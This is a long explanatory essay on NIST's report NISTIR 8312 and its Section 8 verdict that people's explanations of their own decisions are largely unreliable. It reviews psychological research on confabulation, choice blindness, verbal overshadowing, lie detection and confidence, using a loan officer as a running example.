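# Carina Hahn and NISTIR 8312 on how well people explain their own decisions

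## What NISTIR 8312 says about people's explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence is the effort to build AI systems that give reasons for their outputs, so that an applicant can learn why a program turned down her loan, or a doctor why it recommended a treatment. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that such systems should have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that specialises in measurement, published the report in September 2021 as NISTIR 8312. Most of the report deals with machines, but Section 8, about three pages long, uses the same four principles to assess how well people explain their own decisions.

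NISTIR 8312 describes the explanations people give for their own judgments as "largely unreliable". It considers people because a measurement of how well AI systems explain themselves means little without a comparison. Section 8 is a first step towards a human baseline, which is a measurement of how people perform that AI systems can be compared with. It is only a first step because the authors reviewed existing research and did not run experiments or give people scores.

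### Status and authorship

NISTIR 8312 offers its four principles as guidance, and only for systems that are intended or required to be explainable. Its authors accept that many systems may need no explanations. NIST is not a regulator, and a bank or hospital that ignores the principles breaks no law. The report is also not a federal standard, since NIST publishes those in a separate series, the Federal Information Processing Standards. NIST's Interagency or Internal Reports (the "IR" in the number) cover work for outside sponsors and results "of transitory or limited interest", some of which NIST later publishes in fuller form.

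Carina Hahn, the second of the report's seven authors, is a social scientist in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. According to her staff page, *Carina Hahn (Fed)*, she has a doctorate in cognition and neuroscience from the University of Texas at Dallas and studies forensic face identification, in which specialists compare images to judge whether they show the same person. One of her datasets covers which facial features 27 of these specialists prioritised over 24 trials. According to the page, she has also worked on NIST's Explainable AI Team, where she focused on the human side of human-machine collaboration.

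NISTIR 8312 has seven authors and does not list who drafted which part, so the claims in Section 8 belong to all of them. Several of the section's examples come from face recognition and forensic science, which might suggest that Hahn wrote it. But the lead author, P. Jonathon Phillips, has also published on forensic face examiners, and another author, David Broniatowski, wrote a separate NIST report on the psychology of explanation.

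### The four principles

NISTIR 8312 defines an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or the process behind it. A system satisfies the Explanation principle if it supplies an explanation, whatever its quality, even one that is false or that nobody could follow.

The other principles add demands that a user would care about. Under the Meaningful principle, the intended audience has to understand the explanation, so an engineer hunting for a bug and a patient facing surgery need different explanations. Under the Explanation Accuracy principle, the explanation has to reflect correctly why or how the system produced its output. The Knowledge Limits principle says that a system should operate only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. NISTIR 8312 gives the example of a program that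 identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird too blurred to identify, the program should report that instead of guessing at a species.

Understanding and accuracy can conflict. A neuroscientist describing a new finding to a colleague will include technical detail that she omits for undergraduates, and she will change the account again for her parents. The simpler versions are easier to follow but less complete. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow some flexibility in measuring explanation accuracy, since an explanation that omits detail may be the right one for its audience.

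NISTIR 8312 strictly separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision itself is right. Suppose a bank's program turns down a loan applicant who would have defaulted. It reports that her income was too low, but the result depended entirely on her postcode. The explanation is false even though the decision was correct. The program could also wrongly turn down someone who would have repaid in full, yet accurately report that a missed payment three years ago tipped the score.

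The same distinction applies to a human loan officer, but her explanation is much harder to check. An engineer can change the income figure, run the program again and see whether the answer changes, but the loan officer can't judge the same file again as though she had never seen it. The explanation being checked is usually the only evidence of what influenced her decision.

### What counts as an explanation in Section 8

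Section 8 of NISTIR 8312 covers only the reasons people give for their own judgments and decisions, which physicians, judges and forensic scientists often have to provide. It excludes explanations of outside events, such as why the sky is blue.

This makes the verdict much narrower than "largely unreliable" suggests on its own. The report opens with a story about one author's father, who had cancer. His oncologist described the state of the disease, went through the treatment options and answered his questions, and he came away trusting the treatment. The report presents this as the kind of explaining that AI systems could support. But the oncologist was mostly explaining a disease and its treatments, and Section 8 doesn't address whether doctors do that well. It would apply to her answer if the father had asked what made her favour one drug over another.

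### The verdict on each principle

People satisfy the Explanation principle because they can give many kinds of reasons for their decisions, and the principle sets no standard for quality. NISTIR 8312 devotes most of its discussion here to whether giving reasons is good for the person who decides. It cites research in which putting a judgment into words interfered with it, and suggests that experts' skills become automatic with practice and so grow harder to describe. If this is right, explaining decisions can make them less accurate, but this does not count against people's ability to explain. An AI system that became less accurate whenever it had to give reasons would still satisfy the principle.

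In NISTIR 8312, Phillips and colleagues conclude that people's explanations do not meet the Meaningful principle, though they have less support for this than for their conclusions about the other principles. Their two criteria are whether the audience reaches the conclusion the explainer intended and whether audience members agree with one another about what that conclusion is. Their evidence concerns forensic scientists explaining results to jurors, and comes chiefly from a 2015 review by Jackson and colleagues of how jurors understand such testimony. Phillips and colleagues report that the review found most types of explanation from forensic scientists mislead or are prone to confuse, and that proposed improvements do not always have consistent results. They conclude that these explanations fail their criteria. They add that people expect different kinds of explanation for different questions,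 and that individuals vary in what satisfies them.

Part of the difficulty is that forensic results are hard to state. Many forensic scientists and legal scholars favour the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if a trace came from the suspect than if it came from somebody else. In *Reporting and Presenting the Probative Value of Forensic Evidence in the Courtroom*, Neumann, Ranadive and colleagues (2016), four of whom had co-written the review a year earlier, complained that jury researchers had mostly described how jurors perceive the conclusions experts already offer, logical or not, and that few had used theories of memory and reasoning to design better ones. So researchers have documented the failings of courtroom habits more thoroughly than they have tested what a good explainer could achieve.

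The theory that Neumann and colleagues favour also complicates the two tests. It holds that people remember both a precise figure and its gist ("a lot", "not much"), then decide using the least information they think they need. A juror who hears a large likelihood ratio might forget the number and remember only that the evidence is strong, yet still reach the conclusion the expert intended. If the other jurors remembered the same gist, the explanation would pass both tests.

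Some experimental results are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, published in 2015, gave 541 people recruited online a case that depended on either a DNA comparison or a shoeprint comparison. An expert stated the strength of the evidence as the probability of a coincidental match, as a likelihood ratio or as a verbal equivalent of that ratio. In the DNA case, participants' verdicts responded to the strength of the evidence whichever wording the expert used, but in the shoeprint case the wording made a difference. A juror can respond to stronger evidence and still badly misunderstand the figure. Even so, the experiment suggests that comprehension depends on the type of evidence and how it is presented, which is hard to reconcile with a general failure to understand.

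A more basic problem is that the courtroom evidence fits the scope of Section 8 poorly. NISTIR 8312 sets out to examine how people explain the way they reached their own decisions, but the jurors in these studies are trying to understand a finding, such as how strongly a print or a DNA profile points to the defendant. A forensic examiner's conclusion is her own judgment, and NISTIR 8312 calls the case only "analogous" to explainable AI. Still, a study of whether jurors understand "the likelihood ratio is 10,000" doesn't test whether they understand why the examiner settled on that figure. With forensic statistics, people who miss the conclusion may also be unable to follow the reasoning behind it, but this isn't true of a loan officer who tells an applicant, "You missed three payments last year." Most people would understand her, whether or not the missed payments were her real reason. The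 evidence supports a claim about expert testimony on technical findings, and the verdict on the Meaningful principle should be limited to such testimony.

NIST later held a two-day workshop on the courtroom problem, in June 2024. NIST's *Communicating Forensic Findings* (2025) reported that a full review of how forensic scientists communicate their opinions was under way, with a public comment period to come.

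The core of Section 8 is its verdict on Explanation Accuracy. NISTIR 8312 treats a person's explanation as accurate if it truly reflects the mental processes behind the decision, leaving aside whether it is coherent or well put. It concludes that the research does not support the idea that people reliably meet this standard. The evidence includes studies of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice and often defend the option they did not choose, and studies in which people wrongly report which facial features they use to recognise someone. People's explanations could still be accurate much of the time, and NISTIR 8312 gives no estimate of how often they are.

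People have mixed success with the Knowledge Limits principle. NISTIR 8312 narrows the principle to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and considers whether people judge their own ability and accuracy correctly and know when to admit that they do not know. People are often wrong when they estimate their ability relative to others, for instance by guessing the percentile in which their score will fall. Their confidence in a particular decision is more informative, since answers given with high confidence are right more often than answers given with low confidence, though the link can be weak. NISTIR 8312 also cites a study of face perception in which people estimated their scores unreliably but lowered their estimates when the task was harder.

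Confidence in single decisions matches the Knowledge Limits principle more closely than confidence in one's rank among others. A system that follows the principle must withhold an answer that is too doubtful, but it doesn't need to know how it ranks among other systems. A loan officer may wrongly believe that she is better than most of her colleagues and still know which files she should pass to someone else. By this measure, people do somewhat better on Knowledge Limits than the phrase "largely unreliable" implies. There was also little research on machines to compare them with. Phillips and colleagues knew of so little that they left the principle out of their survey of how researchers evaluate AI explanations.

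### From the 2020 draft to the final text

NIST published a first draft in August 2020, with the human comparison as Section 6. In its announcement, NIST asked whether people meet the standards they set for AI and answered that "we don't". Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) quoted the sentence that calls people's explanations of their own judgments largely unreliable. The final report kept that sentence word for word.

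The announcement was less precise than the draft it described. To support the claim about explanations, it quoted a line about people who unknowingly let irrelevant information affect decisions such as jury verdicts. This is primarily a flaw in the decision, but it also becomes a flaw in the explanation when a juror gives her reasons and omits the irrelevant influence.

More than fifty people and organisations, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, commented on the draft. The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, argued that users care more about whether a system is right than about whether its explanation is true. It said they might well prefer a rain forecast that is correct nine times in ten without giving reasons to one that gives reasons but is correct seven times in ten. It asked NIST to include decision accuracy among the properties that make AI trustworthy, and the final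 executive summary lists accuracy as one of them. NIST also held an online workshop on the draft in January 2021, with 563 attendees, where Hahn moderated a panel and closed the first day.

The revision barely changed the four verdicts on people. The main addition to the human comparison is a new opening about a disagreement that the verdicts cannot settle. Some people would hold machines to a much higher standard than humans, and others would be satisfied with machines that are merely as good. NISTIR 8312 leaves open how much better a machine would have to be, in what ways, and how anyone would measure "as good as". It claims only that a human baseline is useful to both groups. The 2020 announcement had described an "apparent double standard", meaning that people demand more transparency from AI decisions than from human ones, but it also quoted Phillips as saying, "I don't think we know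 yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

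## Experiments that check people's reasons against the real cause of a choice

A researcher must know what caused a choice to judge whether the stated reason for it is true. In everyday life, as with the loan officer, that information is usually missing. Experimenters therefore set up situations that give them evidence of the cause independent of what the person says. They can introduce an influence and measure its effect, swap the chosen option for another, or collect enough choices from one person that the pattern shows what mattered to her.

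The results conflict. Phillips and colleagues judged explanation accuracy using studies in which people's reasons were mostly wrong, and the strongest contrary evidence appeared four years after NISTIR 8312.

### Planted influences

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made the classic case against introspection, or looking inward to report one's own mental states or processes. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer raised it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

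In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then named the first example that came to mind in categories such as detergents. The researchers expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to name Tide. Across eight categories, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

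People also credited influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

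Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer "why did you do that?" by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would. People therefore often confabulate, which means they sincerely give a reason that was not the real cause. But the theory also predicts that people will be right whenever the real cause is obvious.

Nisbett and Bellows tested that prediction. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant and then reported how much each detail had affected their ratings. For ratings of her intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the details' real effects (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. People who never saw the file,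 and only guessed how such details would affect someone, were about as accurate as the women on both ratings. If outsiders can match a person's account of her own judgment, the accuracy of her account is not evidence that she arrived at it by introspection.

These studies identify causes for groups but not for individuals, which is an important weakness. If a word pair raises the share of people giving an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of those who gave it would have done so anyway, so a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the influences they planted were often only part of the cause, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'.

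*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that readers who take the stocking study as evidence against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might say that she chose the last pair because it felt softest, and it may really have felt softest to her. If she made a mistake, it was about why the pair felt that way, and her account of her own experience could be accurate without including that.

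### Swapped choices

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was heavily cited but no experimental programme had followed it up. They proposed choice blindness as the remedy. Swapping a person's choice avoids relying on group averages, because the experimenter knows which option each person picked.

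In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at once. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included swaps that people said in later interviews they had noticed.

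Some of the reasons were plainly confabulated, because they mentioned a feature that only the face they had not chosen had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde might claim to have liked the woman's dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the participant was holding a photograph of a solemn face. Many were too general to assign to either photograph.

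Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions, which people might be expected to know better than their taste in strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

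People corrected slightly under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed almost a third of the reversed statements that they had rated at the very end of the scale.

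Phillips and colleagues connect such findings with the "introspection illusion", the mistaken belief that looking inward gives people valuable information about their own minds. Johansson and colleagues found a version of this illusion in participants who had just missed every swap in a face-swapping experiment. When the researchers described such an experiment to them, 84% believed they would have noticed the swaps.

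### What a false reason for a swapped choice shows

One objection to generalizing from these experiments is that someone holding the wrong photograph can't give a true reason for choosing it, because she didn't choose it. A person explaining a choice she really made could give an accurate reason.

In reply, Johansson and colleagues pointed to the reasons they had also collected for choices they had not swapped. Raters who did not know which reasons were which scored both sets and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. If people could consult their real reasons for a choice, one might expect those explanations to be more detailed or more confident than invented ones. On what Johansson and colleagues called a radical reading, confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs to be argued for.

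I think that reading goes too far. Two explanations can sound alike when one is true and the other is false, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which of the ordinary explanations were true, because they never knew why anyone preferred a particular face. Their comparison does show that confidence and detail are poor guides to whether a reason is accurate, so a loan applicant should not believe the officer's explanation just because it is fluent.

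More recent work raises doubts about whether people miss as many swaps as they seem to. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the task and afterwards asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but later identified more than four-fifths of the ones they had not reported. Many had assumed they pressed the wrong key or that the mismatch was part of the experiment. Of the ten people who reported nothing, eight said they had gone along with the swap and given reasons for the picture in front of them. Because they knew the choice was not theirs, this was not confabulation.

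The result was much weaker with faces. In the second experiment, 23 people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened at swapped faces whether or not they said anything. Grassi and colleagues took this as a sign of surprise, but wider pupils aren't proof that someone consciously knew about the swap. Johansson and colleagues had also let people who suspected a swap sort through their photographs, and still found a total detection rate of only 26%. Silent detection probably accounts for part of choice blindness. It doesn't explain why people argued at length for moral views they had just rejected, though Grassi and colleagues suspect that reluctance to challenge an experimenter also matters in face-to-face studies.

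### Recognising people

In perception experiments, researchers can check people's reasons without a swap. To find out which part of a picture people use to recognise someone, they can cover parts of it. If people succeed with the face hidden and fail when they see only the face, they must be using the body. Rice, Phillips and O'Toole (2013) found that people who had identified someone by the body reported using the face. The study's second author, P. Jonathon Phillips, later led the work on NISTIR 8312.

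This finding is directly relevant to forensic face examiners, who may have to explain an identification in court. It is weaker evidence about a loan officer, because people can be wrong about how they recognised a face and still know why they turned down a flat. Nisbett and Wilson noted that psychologists in 1977 already accepted that people have almost no awareness of how they perceive and remember things, but called it "a substantial leap" to extend this to judgment and choice.

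### Brain activity before a decision

Phillips and colleagues also cite evidence from Soon and colleagues (2008) that neural signs of a decision can appear up to ten seconds before a person is aware of deciding. Soon and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. The early activity correctly predicted their choice about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

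That is better than chance but too low to show that the person had already decided, since a slight leaning towards one button, which the person could still overrule, would produce the same figure. The task also gave people no reason to prefer either button, and they were asked when they had decided, not why, so they gave no reasons that the brain signals could contradict.

Even a much better prediction would not show whether people's reasons are accurate. Suppose a scan could predict a loan officer's refusal ten seconds before she knew of it herself. Her brain might have been responding to the missed payments during those ten seconds, in which case "I refused because of the missed payments" would be true. The timing would show that she became aware of the decision late, but her explanation is about what caused it. NISTIR 8312 also cites evidence that people decide first and attach reasons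 afterwards, which leaves the same question open because a reason put into words after a decision can still be correct.

### Choices between options with several attributes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about people. Their five studies involved 1,144 Americans and used no hidden influence or swap. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, using a table that described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

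To score these reports, Morris and colleagues fitted statistical models to each person's choices to estimate the weights that best accounted for them. If someone keeps taking expensive flats near her office over cheap ones further away, the fitted weight will be large for distance and small for price. They then calculated the correlation between the fitted weights and the weights the person reported.

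Suppose a renter says price accounted for 50% of her decision, size for 30% and distance from work for 20%, but the weights fitted to her choices are 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Attribute | Reported weight | Fitted weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Size | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Distance | 20 | 50 | 30 |

She is exactly right about size but has price and distance the wrong way round, so the correlation is about −0.93. If she had reported 25, 30 and 45, it would have been almost 1. The score measures only whether she knows what she based her choice on, not whether she chose a good flat. This makes it a direct test of explanation accuracy, which researchers can also apply to language models.

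Real participants did far better than this renter. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Morris and colleagues had asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

Part of this success was easy to achieve because around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. When Morris and colleagues excluded everyone who relied on a single attribute, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

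People were less accurate about their method of choosing, such as whether they had relied on one attribute or combined several. Between 35% and 47% described it fully correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others.

In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights behind them. The participants themselves still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though they received no bonus for accuracy. This suggests that they knew something about their decisions that the choices alone did not reveal. That knowledge could have been general self-knowledge ("I hate small homes")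 rather than awareness of the decision as it happened. Morris and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't rule it out.

### Why the results differ

Deception explains some of the disagreement. A swap is something people almost never encounter, and it gives them reason to doubt their memory before they doubt the experimenter. But the students who memorised word pairs were shown their own answers, and they still didn't notice that the word pairs had influenced them.

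Delay doesn't explain much either, since the most accurate reports came after the longest wait. Johansson and colleagues asked for reasons within seconds of a choice, whereas participants in the homes and films studies had to spend at least seven seconds on each of 100 choices before reporting anything. Repetition probably helped, since these participants were describing a habit they had just used a hundred times. Morris and colleagues had also told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, a condition Nisbett and Wilson explicitly said their studies did not cover.

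People's accuracy seems to depend most on the kind of decision and the question asked. Morris and colleagues put every relevant attribute in a table and later asked about those same attributes. The influences in the 1977 studies were things few people would think of as reasons, like the position of stockings on a table. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would be accurate when the real causes were noticeable and plausible, so they would have expected high accuracy about kitchens and floor space.

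The two sides' real disagreement is about outside observers. Nisbett and Wilson held that outsiders should do as well as the person herself, but in the 2025 studies the outsiders did worse. Differences in scoring may partly explain this. Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects, and an outsider who knows what people generally like can match an average. Morris and colleagues scored each person separately, so knowing one's own unusual preferences could improve one's score.

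A loan officer reviewing a form is in some ways like a participant comparing homes. The form lists income, debts and missed payments, and she makes the same kind of decision many times a week, so it is reasonable to expect her to know roughly how much weight she gives each factor. There is much less reason to trust her if she says an applicant's accent made no difference, because the accent isn't on the form and she may not want to believe it mattered. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to choices involving social bias.

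### Observing which features specialists use

Carina Hahn's own recent work avoids self-reports. Professional guidelines tell forensic face examiners to evaluate and describe individual parts of the face. But according to NIST's plan for the study, *Assessing the effectiveness of facial features and developing calibrated facial proficiency tests*, nobody knew how much examiners rely on different parts when they decide. Asking examiners would have run into the problem that Rice, Phillips and O'Toole had found.

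Hahn and three colleagues released the resulting dataset, NIST's *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, in January 2026. In each of the 24 trials, the specialist saw photographs of two people and a third, completely covered photograph of one of them. The specialist uncovered the third face one feature at a time, choosing from nine features, including the eyes, ears, nose and chin, until they could say whose face it was.

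A points system discouraged the specialist from uncovering every feature. A correct answer earned 100 points and a wrong one lost 200. Uncovering the first feature carried no penalty, but each further one deducted 30 points, so answering correctly after uncovering three features earned her only 40. She therefore had a reason to start with the features she found most useful, and the computer recorded her selections.

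This records which information a specialist sought and when she had enough of it, but it does not fully capture her reasons. She might uncover the eyes, learn little from them and base her decision on the nose. She might also rely on different features when she can see a whole face at once. The study did not ask specialists which features they thought they relied on. Asking the same people would allow a direct test of whether their accounts match what they do.

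## Tests of whether explaining harms a decision and whether confidence tracks accuracy

In Section 8 of NISTIR 8312, Phillips and colleagues rely mostly on experiments that score performance when they discuss the Explanation and Knowledge Limits principles. Some measure whether people recognise a face less well after describing it, and others measure whether people are right more often when they feel sure. Neither kind tests whether people's reasons are true, so a loan officer could do well on both and still give false reasons for refusing loans.

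### Describing a face before recognising it

The best-known evidence that words can interfere with a judgment comes from Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*. Participants watched a short video of a staged bank robbery and spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half of them then described the robber in writing, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Of those who had listed capitals, 64% picked the robber from a photo lineup, compared with 39% of those who had described him, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In another of the experiments, people wrote the description straight after the video, and the gap was almost as large (71% without a description, 49% with one).

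Later studies tended to find smaller effects, as Schooler himself pointed out. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore repeated the experiment in laboratories across ten countries, using the original video and photographs. The effect was real, but it depended heavily on timing. Their first protocol accidentally put the description before the 20-minute task instead of after it. In the 31 laboratories that ran this version, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 7). In the 22 that went on to run the intended order, it lowered them by 16 points (12 to 20), and all 22 found a drop.

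These experiments left open whether describing the robber damages people's memory of him, because he was in every lineup. People who had merely become more reluctant to choose anyone would also have identified him less often. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, added lineups that did not include him. Describing him made people more cautious, but those who wrote the description immediately could still tell him from innocent people as well as those who had not described him. People who wrote it after a 20-minute delay were worse at this. Their correct identifications fell from 62% to 38%, while their estimated rate of identifying an innocent suspect fell only from 9% to 7%.

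The descriptions may explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues asked people who had never seen the video to use the descriptions to find the robber among eight photographs. Readers of the immediate descriptions succeeded 14% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and readers of the delayed descriptions only 3%. Witnesses who wrote late may have written vaguer descriptions and then relied on them instead of their memory.

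In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues varied the delay among 4,501 American adults tested online. Describing the robber made almost no difference after 5 or 10 minutes, but it lowered correct identifications by about 7 percentage points after 15 minutes and 6 after 20. Much of the 20-minute result seems to be due to caution. People who had described him chose a wrong face less often (37% against 47%) but said much more often that he was not there (39% against 23%). At 15 minutes, describing him did not change the rate of wrong choices. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* used new materials and also found fewer correct identifications after a description, so the effect is not limited to this video.

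### Judging whether someone is lying

NISTIR 8312's other main example is lie detection. People are usually inaccurate when they have to say outright whether someone is lying, but Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that people do better when a task measures their impression indirectly. They suggest that lie detection may be an unconscious process that conscious judgment interrupts.

Much of this rests on work by ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014). They showed participants videos of suspects in a staged theft, some of whom were lying, then had the participants sort pictures of the suspects along with words about honesty and deceit. Participants responded slightly faster when a liar's picture was paired with words about deceit. Ten Brinke and colleagues took this as a sign that participants had detected the lies without knowing it.

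However, a difference in average response times does not show that people can reliably tell who is lying. Suppose people take 690 milliseconds on average to pair liars with deceit and 700 to pair truth-tellers with it. With enough responses, this difference will be statistically significant. But if individual response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, someone who used a single response to guess who was lying would be right only about 52% of the time. Franz and von Luxburg (2015) raised this objection to the 2014 study. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, likewise complains that researchers compare outcomes on scales that do not match. He concludes that people generally detect lies better through disciplined, effortful thought than through intuition.

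Other evidence also gives the idea little support. In two experiments with 226 people, Moi and Shanks (2015, *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*) found no significant difference in accuracy between judging immediately, judging after conscious deliberation and judging after a period meant to allow unconscious thought. They tested a related theory rather than repeating the 2014 study. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021, *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*) are less dismissive than Levine, but they call the results of indirect methods inconsistent and the mechanism unclear.

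Conscious judges might also do badly for the simpler reason that they have mistaken beliefs about how liars behave. According to *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, most people believe that liars smile more, blink more and avoid eye contact, none of which distinguishes liars from people telling the truth. If so, people need better beliefs, and there is little reason to think they would do better by judging without conscious thought.

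### How much of the claim about explaining survives

The face experiments support the fairly narrow claim that describing a remembered face can make people worse at recognising it, particularly if they wait about 15 minutes or more before describing it. The lie-detection evidence is too weak to add much.

Neither kind of experiment asked anyone to explain a decision. The witnesses described a face before they chose, and the people judging lies gave no reasons for their verdicts. A loan officer who refuses an application and then writes down why can't make the refusal worse by writing, although she might decide differently if she knows beforehand that she will have to justify herself. Phillips and colleagues cite a closer study by Wilson and Schooler (1991), who argued that analysing one's reasons can reduce the quality of preferences and decisions. This is better evidence that explaining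 harms a decision than the experiments on faces or lies, but it still concerns people who analyse their reasons before they have settled on an answer.

The suggestion that experts are especially vulnerable also needs qualifying. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* proposes that the effect is likely when someone's perceptual skill exceeds their verbal skill and does not occur when the two are comparable. On this account, a forensic face examiner who has learned to describe ears and jawlines could be less vulnerable than an untrained person who is good at recognizing faces. A loan officer is at even less risk, because most of what she sees in a file is already in words and numbers.

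### Rank, score and single answers

The evidence on Knowledge Limits mixes up three abilities that need not occur together: ranking oneself against other people, estimating one's own score, and being more confident when right than when wrong.

Suppose a loan officer judges ten applications and gets six right. She is 90% confident in each right answer and 70% confident in each wrong one. Her average confidence is (6 × 90 + 4 × 70) ÷ 10 = 82%, so she overestimates her accuracy by 22 percentage points. Yet her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones. If she declined to judge any application where she was less than 80% sure, she would judge six and get all of them right.

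A colleague also gets six right but is 60% confident about every file. She has estimated her score exactly, but her confidence doesn't help identify the four files she got wrong and should have passed on. We can't tell from either woman's figures how she compares with other loan officers, who might average five right answers or nine.

The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns how people judge their rank against others. Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they had done relative to others. Those in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average (better than 12% of the group) but placed themselves around the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice the gap.

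Critics such as Krueger and Mueller (2002) replied that at least part of the pattern is a statistical artefact. If nobody knew their rank and everyone guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overestimate by about 50 points, and the top quarter would underestimate by about 25. The graph would seem to show that the least competent are uniquely bad at judging their rank, even though everyone is equally ignorant of it. Luck exaggerates the pattern further, because the bottom quarter on any one test includes some people who had a bad day and whose higher estimates were more reasonable than they look.

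This criticism weakens Kruger and Dunning's explanation much more than it weakens NISTIR 8312, which uses their work only to show that most people misjudge their ability relative to others. The people in the imaginary example also misjudge theirs badly.

Zhou and Jenkins (2020) looked for the same effect in face perception and found that people's estimates of their own scores were unreliable but fell when the task was harder. For example, someone might expect to score 90% on an easy set of faces and 75% on a hard one, but score 75% and 60%. Both guesses are too high, but she knows which set she found harder. This self-knowledge is useful, but it applies to whole tests and would not tell her which answers to withhold.

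### Eyewitness confidence

Confidence in a single answer matters most in court, where a jury may have to decide how much to trust a confident witness. Phillips and colleagues cite older research that found only a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy. But they also cite *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, by Wixted, Mickes and Fisher (2018), which argues that confidence does predict accuracy when not too much time has passed since the event and questioning has not contaminated the witness's memory. If a police officer tells a witness that she picked the right man, for instance, she may become more confident without remembering him any better.

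The lineup experiments by Wilson and colleagues fit this argument and connect it with verbal overshadowing. When witnesses identified a suspect with high confidence after the 20-minute delay, the suspect was guilty 95% of the time if they had not described the robber and 91% if they had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Low-confidence identifications were much less accurate in both groups. So describing the robber made people worse at identifying him but did little to change how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Results were poorer when people saw a single photograph instead of a lineup, and in one of those experiments high-confidence identifications were right only about 80% of the time.

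The 95% figure overstates how accurate witnesses were, and more than 5% of the highly confident ones may have picked the wrong face. A police lineup normally contains one suspect and several people whom the police know to be innocent, so Wilson and colleagues counted only a sixth of the wrong choices from lineups without the robber as identifications of an innocent suspect. They also left out wrong choices from lineups that included him. This is reasonable for judging whether an identified suspect is guilty, since nobody would prosecute the people known to be innocent.

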